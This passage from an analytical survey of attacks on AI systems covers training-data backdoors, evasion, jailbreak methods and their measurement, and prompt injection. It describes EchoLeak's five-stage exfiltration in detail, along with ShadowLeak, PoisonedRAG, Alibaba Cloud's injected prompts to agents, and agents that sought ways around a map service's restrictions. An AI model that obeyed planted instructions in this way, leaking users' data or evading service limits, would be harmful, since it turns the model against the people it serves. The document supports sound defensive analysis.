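### Who can still act, and how far the harm goes

System autonomy doesn't matter when the attacker plants the poison, because a model in training isn't acting for anyone, but it does matter once the trigger appears. A backdoor that makes a chatbot print a command will make an agent run it, so the autonomy entry should describe the system in which the model is deployed.

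Retained control differs between the developer and the organisation that deploys the model. The developer can review the data before training, which is the highest level of control, but Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document. After training, the developer can remove the poison and train again, but this is expensive and someone has to find the poison first. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, a technique that traces a model's misbehaviour back to the responsible training examples.

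An organisation that buys a finished model usually can't inspect the training data. Replacing the model prevents further harm, but it can't undo what an agent has already done, such as running the attacker's program and sending out private files. The organisation can limit the effects by making the agent ask before running commands or by confining it to a sandbox. Hu and colleagues recommend such measures because they work whatever the trigger is. The company that trained its assistant on its own mail is both developer and deployer, so it has some control over both the training data and the effects.

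On the impact axis, a poisoned model is at least at the level of stored state, because the change stays in the weights until somebody replaces them. If other organisations run copies and suffer harm, the attack reaches the highest level. But the folder-path backdoor would be in every copy and do damage only where people use such paths, so an analyst should record the number of copies separately from the number of victims.

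A poisoned model doesn't normally spread its poison to other models, so its reproduction number is zero. That could change if another developer trains on its output. Clarke and colleagues warn that developers who combine the outputs of several specialised models may produce the mix of poisoned and clean data that strengthens a backdoor. The new model might then show the unwanted trait in only one subject, and tests that omit that subject would miss it.

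## Are evasion and jailbreaking the same kind of attack?

In both evasion and jailbreaking, the attacker looks for an input that makes a trained model give the wrong response. Neither attack changes the model itself, whereas poisoning changes what it learns. Zhang and colleagues put jailbreaking on the second level of their table but left evasion out, so anyone who wants to classify both on the same axes has to work out how much they have in common.

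### Evasion as a search with a limit

An evader starts with an input *x* that the model labels correctly as *y*, and looks for a change *δ* that makes the model wrong. In the usual notation, he has to

choose *δ* to maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here *f* is the model and *L* is the loss, the measure of error that a developer tries to reduce in training by adjusting the weights while the data stays fixed. The evader leaves the weights fixed and changes the data to raise the loss. The size of that change is ‖*δ*‖, and *ε* is the limit on it.

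Researchers measure the size of a change to an input in several ways. In the NIST guide, Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that limit the largest change to any one value, the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, or the number of values changed. Faint noise over a whole photograph is small by the first measure, and a sticker is small by the third.

Suppose the company's spam filter scores each message on three features, all scaled from 0 to 1: sales words (*x*₁), links (*x*₂) and words typical of the company's ordinary mail (*x*₃). It calculates *s* = 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − *x*₃ − 2 and blocks the message if *s* is above zero.

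A spammer's message has the values (0.6, 0.5, 0.3), so *s* = 1.2 + 1.5 − 0.3 − 2 = 0.4 and the filter blocks it. The spammer can change each feature by at most 0.1. He uses fewer sales words and links, which have positive weights, and more ordinary words, which have a negative weight. The new values (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) give *s* = 1.0 + 1.2 − 0.4 − 2 = −0.2, and the message gets through. If the filter converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the probability of spam falls from 60% to 45%. The loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.51 to 0.80.

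The score fell by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6. Cutting links alone, the feature with the most weight, would have lowered it by 0.3 and left the message blocked. Small changes work because they add up, and the more features there are, the smaller each change can be. With 3,000 features of the same average weight, changes of 0.0001 each would also lower the score by 0.6. A photograph usually has many more values than that. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known example from 2013, in which faint noise led a model to classify a picture of a school bus as an ostrich.

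In a neural network the best direction depends on the input, so the attacker calculates it from the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each value. The Fast Gradient Sign Method does this once and moves every value by *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. On the linear spam filter, that single step is the exact solution. Projected Gradient Descent takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it.

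### Evasion without seeing the model

These methods are white-box, because the attacker needs the model's weights. A black-box attacker can often estimate what he needs. If the spam filter reports its scores, the spammer can recover all three weights with four queries, one for the original message and one after slightly changing each feature. Raising *x*₂ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, so its weight is 3.

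If the filter reveals only whether it blocked a message, the attacker has to find the boundary between blocked and allowed messages by trial and error. One method takes random steps along this boundary and discards those that don't help. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with white-box methods and try the result on the real target. This often works, possibly because different models learn similar boundaries.

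### Glasses, stickers and wigs

An attacker who puts an object in front of a camera can't set the pixels directly. The object has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. One solution is to choose the change that maximises the average loss over many simulated views, so that the attack doesn't depend on any one view.

Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. Systems that locate objects as well as classify them are harder to fool, because they process many regions of the image at different scales and the attack has to succeed in several of them.

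Evaders outside the laboratory have mostly used cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that US state agencies used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks or held up pictures and videos of others. According to prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences verified in a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers who examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain found 100 evasion attempts, which used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories doubt that calculating gradients is the practical way to attack most AI systems.

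A wig is a large change by all three measures. Researchers use the limit *ε* as a convention for comparing attacks, and it roughly means "a person would not notice". A real attacker usually has to make sure that the altered thing still does its job. Spam must still sell the watch, malware must still run, and the man in the wig must still match the photograph on the licence.

### Jailbreaking as a search over prompts

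An employee asks the company's assistant for something its provider has trained it to refuse. When it refuses, he rewrites the request and tries again. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, formalise this as a search for a transformation *T*. The attacker turns a harmful prompt *P* into *T*(*P*) and gives that to the model *M*. He succeeds if

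Judge(*M*(*T*(*P*)), *P*) = true,

where the judge decides whether the answer fulfils the original request. The judge compares the answer with *P* and not with *T*(*P*), since the rewriting may have hidden what the attacker wants.

There are four broad ways to look for *T*:

- Role-play puts the request inside a story or gives the model a character for whom the answer would seem normal.
- Automated search changes the wording again and again, guided by the model's internals, its answers or a second model's suggestions.
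- Long conversations approach the forbidden subject gradually, so that each step looks consistent with the last.
- Other encodings and media put the request into a cipher, a rarely used language, a picture or a sound recording, where safety training may be thinner.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar list and note that attacks often combine its entries. Xu and colleagues sort attacks by mechanism into seven types. Only 6 of the 34 attacks they compare need full access to the target model. The rest work through the ordinary prompt box, some with help from a substitute model.

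Jailbreaking has much in common with evasion. Both attackers have input access and search for inputs that work against a fixed model. GCG uses gradients to find its strings of characters, as white-box evasion does to find its inputs, and both kinds of input carry over to other models. Evasion researchers have found "universal" patterns that make a classifier mislabel most of the images they are added to. Similarly, a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests.

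The boundary between evasion and jailbreaking is also unsettled. In one attack, the attacker writes a forbidden word in ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters, so that a chatbot answers a question it would refuse if the word were written normally. Zhang and colleagues list this under jailbreaking. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it in their chapter on evasion, because both versions of the question mean the same thing and the model should have treated them alike.

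### What jailbreaking changes

Jailbreaking has no agreed *ε*, or limit on the size of the attacker's change to the input. Replacing a one-line question with twenty turns of conversation about a novel is a large change, and nobody has proposed a distance that would separate permissible rewritings from the rest. Some defences against evasion, such as randomised smoothing, which tests a model's prediction under added noise, can support a guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. Developers can't state such a guarantee for jailbreaks without a measure of size.

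Anyone can check whether a car's vision system misread a stop sign, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer fulfils a harmful request takes judgement. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that judgement matters by running eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and scoring the results in three ways. When every answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, translating requests into rarely used languages was the best attack, succeeding 96.0% of the time. When a language model scored whether the answers were specific and convincing, the same attack came last, at 2.7%. In one sample of 50 answers, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

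Ranking the judges from lenient to strict wouldn't solve this, because their order changes with the attack. A third method, a trained classifier, scored the translation attack at 62.7% but a science-fiction role-play at zero, while the language model scored the role-play at 37.3%. Companies and attackers disagree in much the same way. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and that the company replied that it was not a real one.

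The two attackers also want opposite things from the model. An evader wants it to be wrong, while someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for hacking advice wants the advice to be correct. A model can therefore comply and still be useless to the jailbreaker if its instructions don't work.

Finally, the jailbreaker is the user and sees every answer, whereas an evader may not see them all. But this is only a tendency. The man in the wig was also the user of the system he deceived, and could try again if it rejected him.

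### Success within *k* tries

Because a jailbreaker can keep trying, his chance of success depends on how many tries he gets. If each try works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
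| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If one study reports a 63% success rate with 100 tries allowed and another reports 10% with only one, the second study's attack is ten times as effective per try. Without *k*, the number of tries allowed, readers can't tell from a success rate which attack is better or which model is safer.

Nguyen and colleagues found that two attacks on the model Vicuna swapped rank when the limit on responses changed. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a science-fiction role-play by 64% to 32% when it had up to 25 responses and the role-play had one. When each had at most five, the role-play won by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of tries doesn't explain the whole reversal.

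The formula overestimates the role-play's success rate over repeated tries. If every try had a 32% chance, at least one of five tries should succeed 1 − 0.68⁵ = 85% of the time, but the measured rate was 66%. This is probably because requests differ in difficulty, just as reviewers differ in skill, so extra tries help less.

Even so, repeating a request can be enough, without any trick. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 requests, unaltered, 100 times each. The language-model judge had found no successes in the single-try test. With 100 tries, it found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave 42%. If all the requests were equally hard, a 50% success rate over 100 tries would imply about a 0.7% chance of success per try. A test that tried each of the 50 requests once would then have about a 71% chance of finding no successes, and a developer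 might conclude that the model always refuses.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 tries. This may partly explain why the check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100% in the same experiment.

### From early success rates to the models of 2026

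The early results, many of which Zhang and colleagues list, are now mainly of historical interest. GCG succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna. PAIR's rewritten requests succeeded 71% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 34% on GPT-4. Some role-play templates worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT models and stayed online for more than 240 days. Human attackers using several turns got past defences more than 70% of the time, while automated attacks on the same defences succeeded less than 10% of the time. These studies used different judges and different numbers of tries, so their percentages can't be used to rank the attacks.

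The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that AISI's testers had found one in every system they examined, but that the effort required had grown for some models. Extracting answers about biological misuse from one model took 10 minutes using a publicly known method, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new method.

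Progress was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team (the staff who play the attackers), contrasts five hours for jailbreaks involving biological misuse with 10 minutes for those involving other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097), and AISI attributes most of the rest to the work companies put into defences.

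In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its experts also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), probably describing the same test, says it took about six hours.

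Later models did much better in their developers' own tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that older models do badly in tests of this kind because attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned the attacks. OpenAI ran these tests without the extra filters that protect the public service. Astra also improved on its predecessors in a separate test, in which attackers adapted over several turns and the model passed only if it withstood all *n* attempts.

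Anthropic gave its automated attackers up to 400 turns and let them rewind the conversation whenever the system blocked them. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the attackers succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. The 5.4% figure and the 8.5% of requests that Astra failed to refuse don't show which company's model is harder to jailbreak, because the first comes from long, adaptive attacks on simple hacking tasks and the second from a set of requests to a model.

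Neither company had closed the channel. 0DIN, a firm that catalogues jailbreaks, found that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, which left 0DIN less time to test it, so a smaller *k* may explain part of the last drop. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* quotes Anthropic's view that perfect resistance is probably not yet possible for any provider.

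If some jailbreaks will always get through, it makes sense to rate how severe each one is, and Anthropic has drafted a scale for this. The scale adds up four ratings, including how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a practical attack and how easily others could discover it, according to SecurityBrief UK. For Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak in the scale's critical band. The classifiers that guard the model still block some harmless requests, a drawback Anthropic accepted.

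The 2026 reviews are more cautious than the developers. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 116 attacks and 63 defences, and tests nine of the attacks on two small models. It concludes that a model that reliably refuses plain harmful requests may still be jailbroken, and that how well a defence works varies greatly with the model and the attack. Neither test model is as large as Astra or Fable, but the first conclusion fits Fable 5, which blocked every hacking task when the testers didn't attempt evasion.

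### Placing the two attacks

Evasion and jailbreaking are both normally classified as input access, at preparation and at execution. Evasion has no fixed position on victim control or spread of harm, because the consequences of a wrong label depend on the attacked system.

| Attack | Access | First victim's retained control | Impact scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter, with a person checking the mail | Input | Review | One output |
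| Self-driving car, altered stop sign | Input | Interrupt, if somebody notices in time; cannot undo a crash | One output, repeated for each car that passes |
| Face check for benefit claims | Input | Only undo, if the agency can recover the money | Other organisations |
| Jailbreak of a hosted chatbot | Input | Interrupt; cannot undo once the user has the answer | One output or one session |

In the first row, a person can discard the spam before it has any effect. In the second row, the car brakes or fails to brake within seconds, and someone may die. The severity of that harm belongs in a separate note. In the third row, the face service makes the mistake and a state agency loses the money. The systems also differ in autonomy, from sorting mail to driving.

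The phishing detector sent human analysts only the pages it was uncertain about. If an attacker made it confidently misclassify a page, the analysts would never see that page, so the control entry for that attack should not be "review".

For jailbreaking, the relevant control is the provider's. A provider can stop an answer while the model is producing it, close the account, and change its safeguards to protect against the next attempt, but it can't take back what the user has already read. With a downloaded model, the developer can't do any of this because, as AISI points out, it no longer hosts the weights.

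The direct impact of a jailbreak is text. A single prompt affects one output, and a long conversation affects one session. Zhang and colleagues put the whole family at the session level. If the user uses the answer to break into a hospital's computers, the harm reaches another organisation, but the break-in is a separate attack carried out with AI and needs its own record. The jailbreak's record can mention it as a consequence. Otherwise the same prompt and answer would be classified differently depending on whether the user was merely curious or a criminal.

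In attacker access, victim control and spread of harm, evading a spam filter is more like jailbreaking a chatbot than like fooling a face check, although the spam filter and face check attacks are both evasion.

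## How does prompt injection turn what a system reads into orders?

A language model can take an instruction from an email or a web page as readily as from its user. An attacker who uses prompt injection may therefore never type a prompt into the system, whereas a jailbreaker types a request and hopes the model will comply.

### One stream of text

The assistant's model receives the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the emails in one context window. Programmers mark where each part begins, but the markers are also text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace the weakness to this arrangement. The parts deserve different degrees of trust, but the model processes them as a single sequence, so an email that imitates an instruction can influence the answer as the real instructions do.

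Ordinary software once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. A website might paste a visitor's name into a database command, and a visitor who typed part of a command instead of a name could get the database to run it. The usual cure is to send the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as part of the command. This cure isn't available for a language model, which has no separate slot for data. Zhang and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns that prompt injection may turn out worse than SQL injection, and OpenAI, which acknowledges that a complete solution is unlikely.

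A strict separation would also prevent work that people want done. If an employee tells the assistant to do whatever is on the list Maria sent, the list is both a document and a set of instructions. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks and found that existing benchmarks mostly leave them out. A defence that makes an agent ignore every instruction it reads can therefore do well on those benchmarks but be useless to the employee. The assistant has to follow Maria's list and ignore a stranger's, so it must keep track of whose authority it is using.

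### The confused deputy

Security engineers met this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It belonged to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to its own folder so that it could keep a statistics file there.

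Tymshare's billing records were in the same folder. One user told the compiler to save his debugging notes to the billing file. He didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with his notes.

Hardy calls the compiler a deputy because it acted for two masters, with some authority from each and no way to keep the two authorities apart. Tymshare first let the compiler declare which authority it was using for each action, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred *capabilities*. A capability identifies a file and grants permission to write to it, so a user who wants notes written to a file has to give the compiler a capability for that file. The user at Tymshare would have had no capability for the billing file to give.

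The email assistant is also a deputy. It can read whatever the employee can read, and a stranger's email may get it to use that access for the stranger. The compiler correctly treated the file name as a file name, and its only mistake was about whose permission to use. A language model can also mistake the stranger's text for an order. Capabilities help only with the mistake about permission. If the assistant holds a capability for only one folder, no email can make it leak another.

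### Whose wishes the attacker overrides

A direct injection overrides the wishes of the organisation that deployed the system, an indirect injection overrides the user's, and a jailbreak overrides the provider's. Suppose a shop has a program that is supposed to translate whatever customers type in their reviews. If a customer types a request for the program's hidden instructions and gets them, that is a direct injection, because the program has treated data as an order.

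Zhang and colleagues separate prompt injection from jailbreaking by the attacker's objective. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), however, write in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, that the two terms "frequently denote the same attack". They give this overlap as a reason for their choice of names but did not measure how often it occurs. They name attacks by technique and use "jailbreak" to describe a result. Their guide therefore lists prompt injection as one attack and has a separate list of eleven impacts, with entries for bypassed safeguards and leaked internal data.

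The two positions are closer than they look, since both treat getting past the safety rules as something the attacker achieves. The Japanese scheme also works well for an email that makes the assistant break its safety rules and then send out a file, because this can be classified as one attack with two impacts, without having to choose between two names.

However, merging the terms hides a difference in technique. An employee who keeps rewording a forbidden request is making a real request, not passing off data as an instruction. The model's only mistake is to grant it, so a perfect barrier between instructions and emails wouldn't stop him. It seems better to keep both terms and apply both when a stranger's email gets the assistant to break the provider's rules.

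### EchoLeak, from email to leak

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how an indirect injection becomes a theft. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. An outsider can't type anything to it, but he can send its users email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how his team at the security company Aim built the attack, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, retrace it as a case study. It had five stages:

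1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. They read as if they were meant for the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts lets them through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the email along with the company's own documents. To make this likely, the team wrote a long email that touched on many common office subjects.
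3. The model reads everything together and follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in front of it and includes it in the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's app tries to display the image and so sends a request to that address. The app was supposed to contact only approved sites, but one of them, a Microsoft service, passed the request on.
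5. The attacker reads the information in his server's records.

People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, though she does have to use Copilot. The model's confusion causes stage 3, while stage 4 relies on a more traditional weakness in web software. If either Copilot or the app had worked properly, nothing would have leaked.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak shows that the attack worked on a widely used product, but it is not a case of actual theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10, compared with Microsoft's 9.3, although in both descriptions the attacker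 needed no privileges and no action by the user.

Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for an attack in which untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data. He argues that narrower terms lead to narrower and better defences, as happened with one kind of memory error in ordinary programs. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the pattern wasn't new and hardly needed its own name. Ravia's own comparison supports Willison, since Ravia likens the email to an unprivileged program that uses a privileged one to fetch things on its behalf, which is Hardy's confused deputy.

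### EchoLeak on the three axes

The attacker had content access when he prepared the attack and when it ran. The victim organisation had almost no control. Nobody could review the request before it left, the attack was over in an instant, and the leak could not be reversed. Ravia knew of no setting an administrator could have changed to prevent it. The entry for retained control is therefore "cannot undo".

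The best entry for impact scope is "connected systems", because the attack could have leaked text from the employee's mailbox, files or team chats. This entry describes potential harm, since no theft is known. The attack did not spread itself, so its reproduction number was zero.

Zhang and colleagues list EchoLeak at level 4 of their table, under agentic exploitation. Set beside the entries for levels 3 and 4, it fits neither completely:

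| | Attacker access | System autonomy | Impact scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, indirect prompt injection | Third-party content | Model retrieves, system acts | Persistent state changes |
| EchoLeak | An email | Copilot retrieves and answers; the app loads an image | Data leaks from connected systems, which stay unchanged |
| Level 4, agentic exploitation | Tool chains, MCP servers | Agent plans and acts autonomously | Cascade across systems |

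The attacker's access and Copilot's autonomy both fit level 3. The attacker touched no tool, and Copilot answered a question without planning anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, it could not send an email by itself. Only the scope resembles level 4. Zhang and colleagues mention EchoLeak when discussing how injections do more damage once a system has tools and permissions, so they probably chose the level by the consequences. Ravia, who helped find the flaw, thinks indirect prompt injection is the best fit. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish catalogue of software flaws, classifies the flaw as command injection, a category that also covers ordinary software.

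A similar attack called ShadowLeak fits the word "agentic" better, because the agent itself carried out the attacker's instructions. Its target was ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web for its user and can also connect to a Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an email with visually hidden instructions to search the inbox for sensitive data and then visit a web address containing that data. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

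The attacker's access is the same in both cases, namely one email. His choice of target decides how much autonomy he can exploit.

### Planted facts instead of planted orders

PoisonedRAG, the 2024 attack that plants five documents for each target question, is harder to classify because its documents contain false facts and don't need to contain orders. Suppose someone adds five pages to the company's shared drive, all giving the same wrong phone number for the accounts department. When an employee asks for the number, the assistant finds the pages and repeats the wrong number. It has used the pages as sources of information, as it should. If prompt injection means following data as an instruction, this isn't prompt injection.

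Researchers nevertheless differ in how they classify the poisoning of collections that a system searches. Zhang and colleagues mention PoisonedRAG, one such attack, under both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Wang and colleagues add a third category to direct and indirect injection, called supply-chain injection, for hostile material in either a training set or a collection that the system searches. Kiribuchi and colleagues match their prompt injection entry to several techniques in a catalogue kept by the US organisation MITRE, including the poisoning of such collections.

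One way to decide is to imagine a model that never obeys anything it reads in a document. EchoLeak would fail against this model at stage 3, but the wrong phone number would still get through. The company would have to stop the wrong number by checking who wrote the pages or comparing them with a source it trusts. PoisonedRAG therefore uses the same access as an indirect injection but works by a different mechanism.

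The three axes don't distinguish planted orders from planted false facts. An attacker who puts either in the shared drive has content access, and the material remains in stored state until somebody deletes it. The employee's control may also be the same. Two attacks can therefore have the same place on all three axes but need different defences, so an analyst should note whether the planted text works as an order or as a false statement.

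False statements can be as dangerous as orders. The fraudulent invoice in the earlier example could contain an instruction to use a new bank account, or just a statement that the supplier's account has changed. An agent with permission to pay bills might send the money in either case.

### How often injections succeed

The older figures that Zhang and colleagues collected are now out of date. In the InjecAgent benchmark, planted instructions worked on a GPT-4 agent in 24% of cases, and in about 47% with enhanced attacks. The 2025 International AI Safety Report put the combined success rate of injections and jailbreaks at roughly 50% when attackers had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 6.7% chance, since 1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ is about 50%.

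In an indirect injection, the attacker usually sees no answers but can repeat the attempt by writing to more people. If an email has a 1% chance of succeeding against each of the 500 assistants that read it, it will succeed against five on average. Assistants that run on the same model tend to fail on the same text, so the successes probably won't be spread evenly over many campaigns, and one email might compromise dozens of assistants while another compromises none.

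A more recent test comes from Cloudflare, a company that runs other people's websites and programs on its network. In March 2026 it found customers' scripts containing notes meant to mislead the AI models auditing them. *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes how Cloudflare's researchers took 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and added similar notes claiming that the code was safe. They tested seven models with 18,400 calls in all, about 26 for each script and model.

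The most vulnerable model, one of the cheaper ones, detected 90% of the scripts without added notes and 67% with 20 notes added. Adding more than 1,000 notes helped the attacker less, because some models treated the repetition as a warning sign. Across all the models, detection fell to 53% when the notes made up less than 1% of the file.

File size may explain part of that last result. Notes probably make up a tiny share of a very long file, and the models detected only 12–18% of malicious scripts in files over 3 megabytes, regardless of the notes' content. An attacker could be more likely to evade detection by hiding code in a large library than by writing notes to the auditor.

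Cloudflare calls these notes indirect prompt injection, but they have a lot in common with evasion. The attacker submits his own script to a system that sorts good from bad, and he wants the wrong label, like the spammer with the disguised message. He therefore has input access. The percentages don't show how often a hidden order would make an email assistant send out a file, because the auditor only labels scripts.

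### When a service sends orders to its customers' agents

In December 2026, a large company, Alibaba Cloud, sent a prompt injection to an AI agent. A Chinese developer was using the agent to operate the company's official command-line tool, a program for managing rented servers by typed commands. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some of his routine queries stopped returning data after about an hour and instead returned some 7,000 characters of English text addressed to the agent. The text contained requests for the computer's login name and public internet address, as well as the agent's model, current task and instructions.

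The developer didn't provide any of this, and there is no evidence that any other user's agent did. He tested whether someone had tampered with his connection and found a valid Alibaba certificate. According to *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the text also appeared when he used a different program that identified itself as the official tool, and disappeared when he changed the version number that program gave. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

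Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the text. It described the text as a countermeasure against suspected abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests from an agent, and said it would use any answers only for security. That trigger doesn't fully explain why a single request could return the text. The company has promised to use countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

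Howard and Longstaff's definition of an attack depends on what the system's owner has approved. The agent was acting for the developer, who had not agreed to report his login name or his instructions. By that definition the text was an attempted attack, even if Alibaba Cloud meant it as a defence. The company may refuse requests to its own servers or close an account, but that does not give it authority over what an agent discloses from somebody else's computer. If the developer's requests were also an abuse of the service, as the company suspected, there would be two attacks to record, one by each side.

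An error message can legitimately contain an instruction. Services often tell a program to wait a minute and try again, and a good agent does so. If the developer had signed a contract allowing this kind of questioning, the text would have been an odd but authorised way to do it. The case is fairly simple to classify as content access because Alibaba Cloud, although it publishes the tool, wrote the text into replies that the agent would read. The developer could review the request before anything happened, but an agent that answered on its own would have left its owner with no way to take the information back.

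A case from October 2026 also tests the definition. Agents running on Tencent's cloud had made more than 2,600 attempts to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, and had sometimes looked for ways around its restrictions. According to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*, researchers tracking the agents put invisible text on a website to advertise a message service, with partly false claims about what it could do. Several agents wrote to the service, and the researchers asked about their tasks and operating instructions. One agent described its task but declined to reveal more about its system, citing security.

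Tencent said the agents came from tests of outside models and that some had browsed in ways it did not intend. The researchers used false, hidden text to get information out of these agents, whose owner, as far as anyone knows, had not agreed to it. They were investigating a real nuisance, and many people would take their side. But an analyst who records Alibaba Cloud as the attacker in the December case also has to record the researchers as attackers in the October one, and can put their better reasons in a note.

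## How do attacks on agents use tools, memory and other agents?

EchoLeak reached Copilot through an email it read. An attacker can also reach an agent through the tools it installs, the notes it keeps and the other agents it talks to, often by planting something long before it takes effect.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 papers, advisories and incident reports available by July 2026, and found 284 distinct attacks on agents in them. They counted two attacks separately if they worked differently or needed different access, but not if only the wording or the target model differed. Each attack went into one of eight classes:

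| Class | Attacks | What the attack depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and actions | 70 | A manipulated tool description, input format or tool |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | Data that the agent follows as an instruction |
| Skills and supply chain | 51 | A reusable component that somebody installs |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | Stored material that the agent looks up |
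| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | The agent's ability to run code or operate a browser |
| Backdoors | 19 | Planted behaviour that a trigger sets off |
| Multi-agent | 18 | Messages that pass from agent to agent |
| Goals and planning | 11 | A diverted goal or plan |

In 31 of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks, the planted material takes effect when the agent later recalls it. In 53 of the 70 tool attacks, it takes effect when the agent chooses or calls a tool. A test that covers a single exchange can miss both kinds of attack.

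These counts cover attacks that researchers have written about, so they don't show how common the attacks are. One paper can also contribute several attacks. Truong-Le and colleagues put an attack in the memory class only if it could not work without the stored material, which partly explains why most attacks in this class take effect only when the agent recalls that material.

### Misleading tool descriptions

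A poisoned tool description relies on the way MCP introduces tools to a model. *ChainWatch* (2026) describes the protocol's three parts: a host, a client and a server. They work together as follows:

1. The host is the application that the user sees, such as a coding assistant. Its client connects to a server, which is a program that offers tools.
2. The server sends a list of its tools, with a name, a description and an input format for each.
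3. The host puts the list in the model's context window.
4. When the user asks for something, the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
5. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

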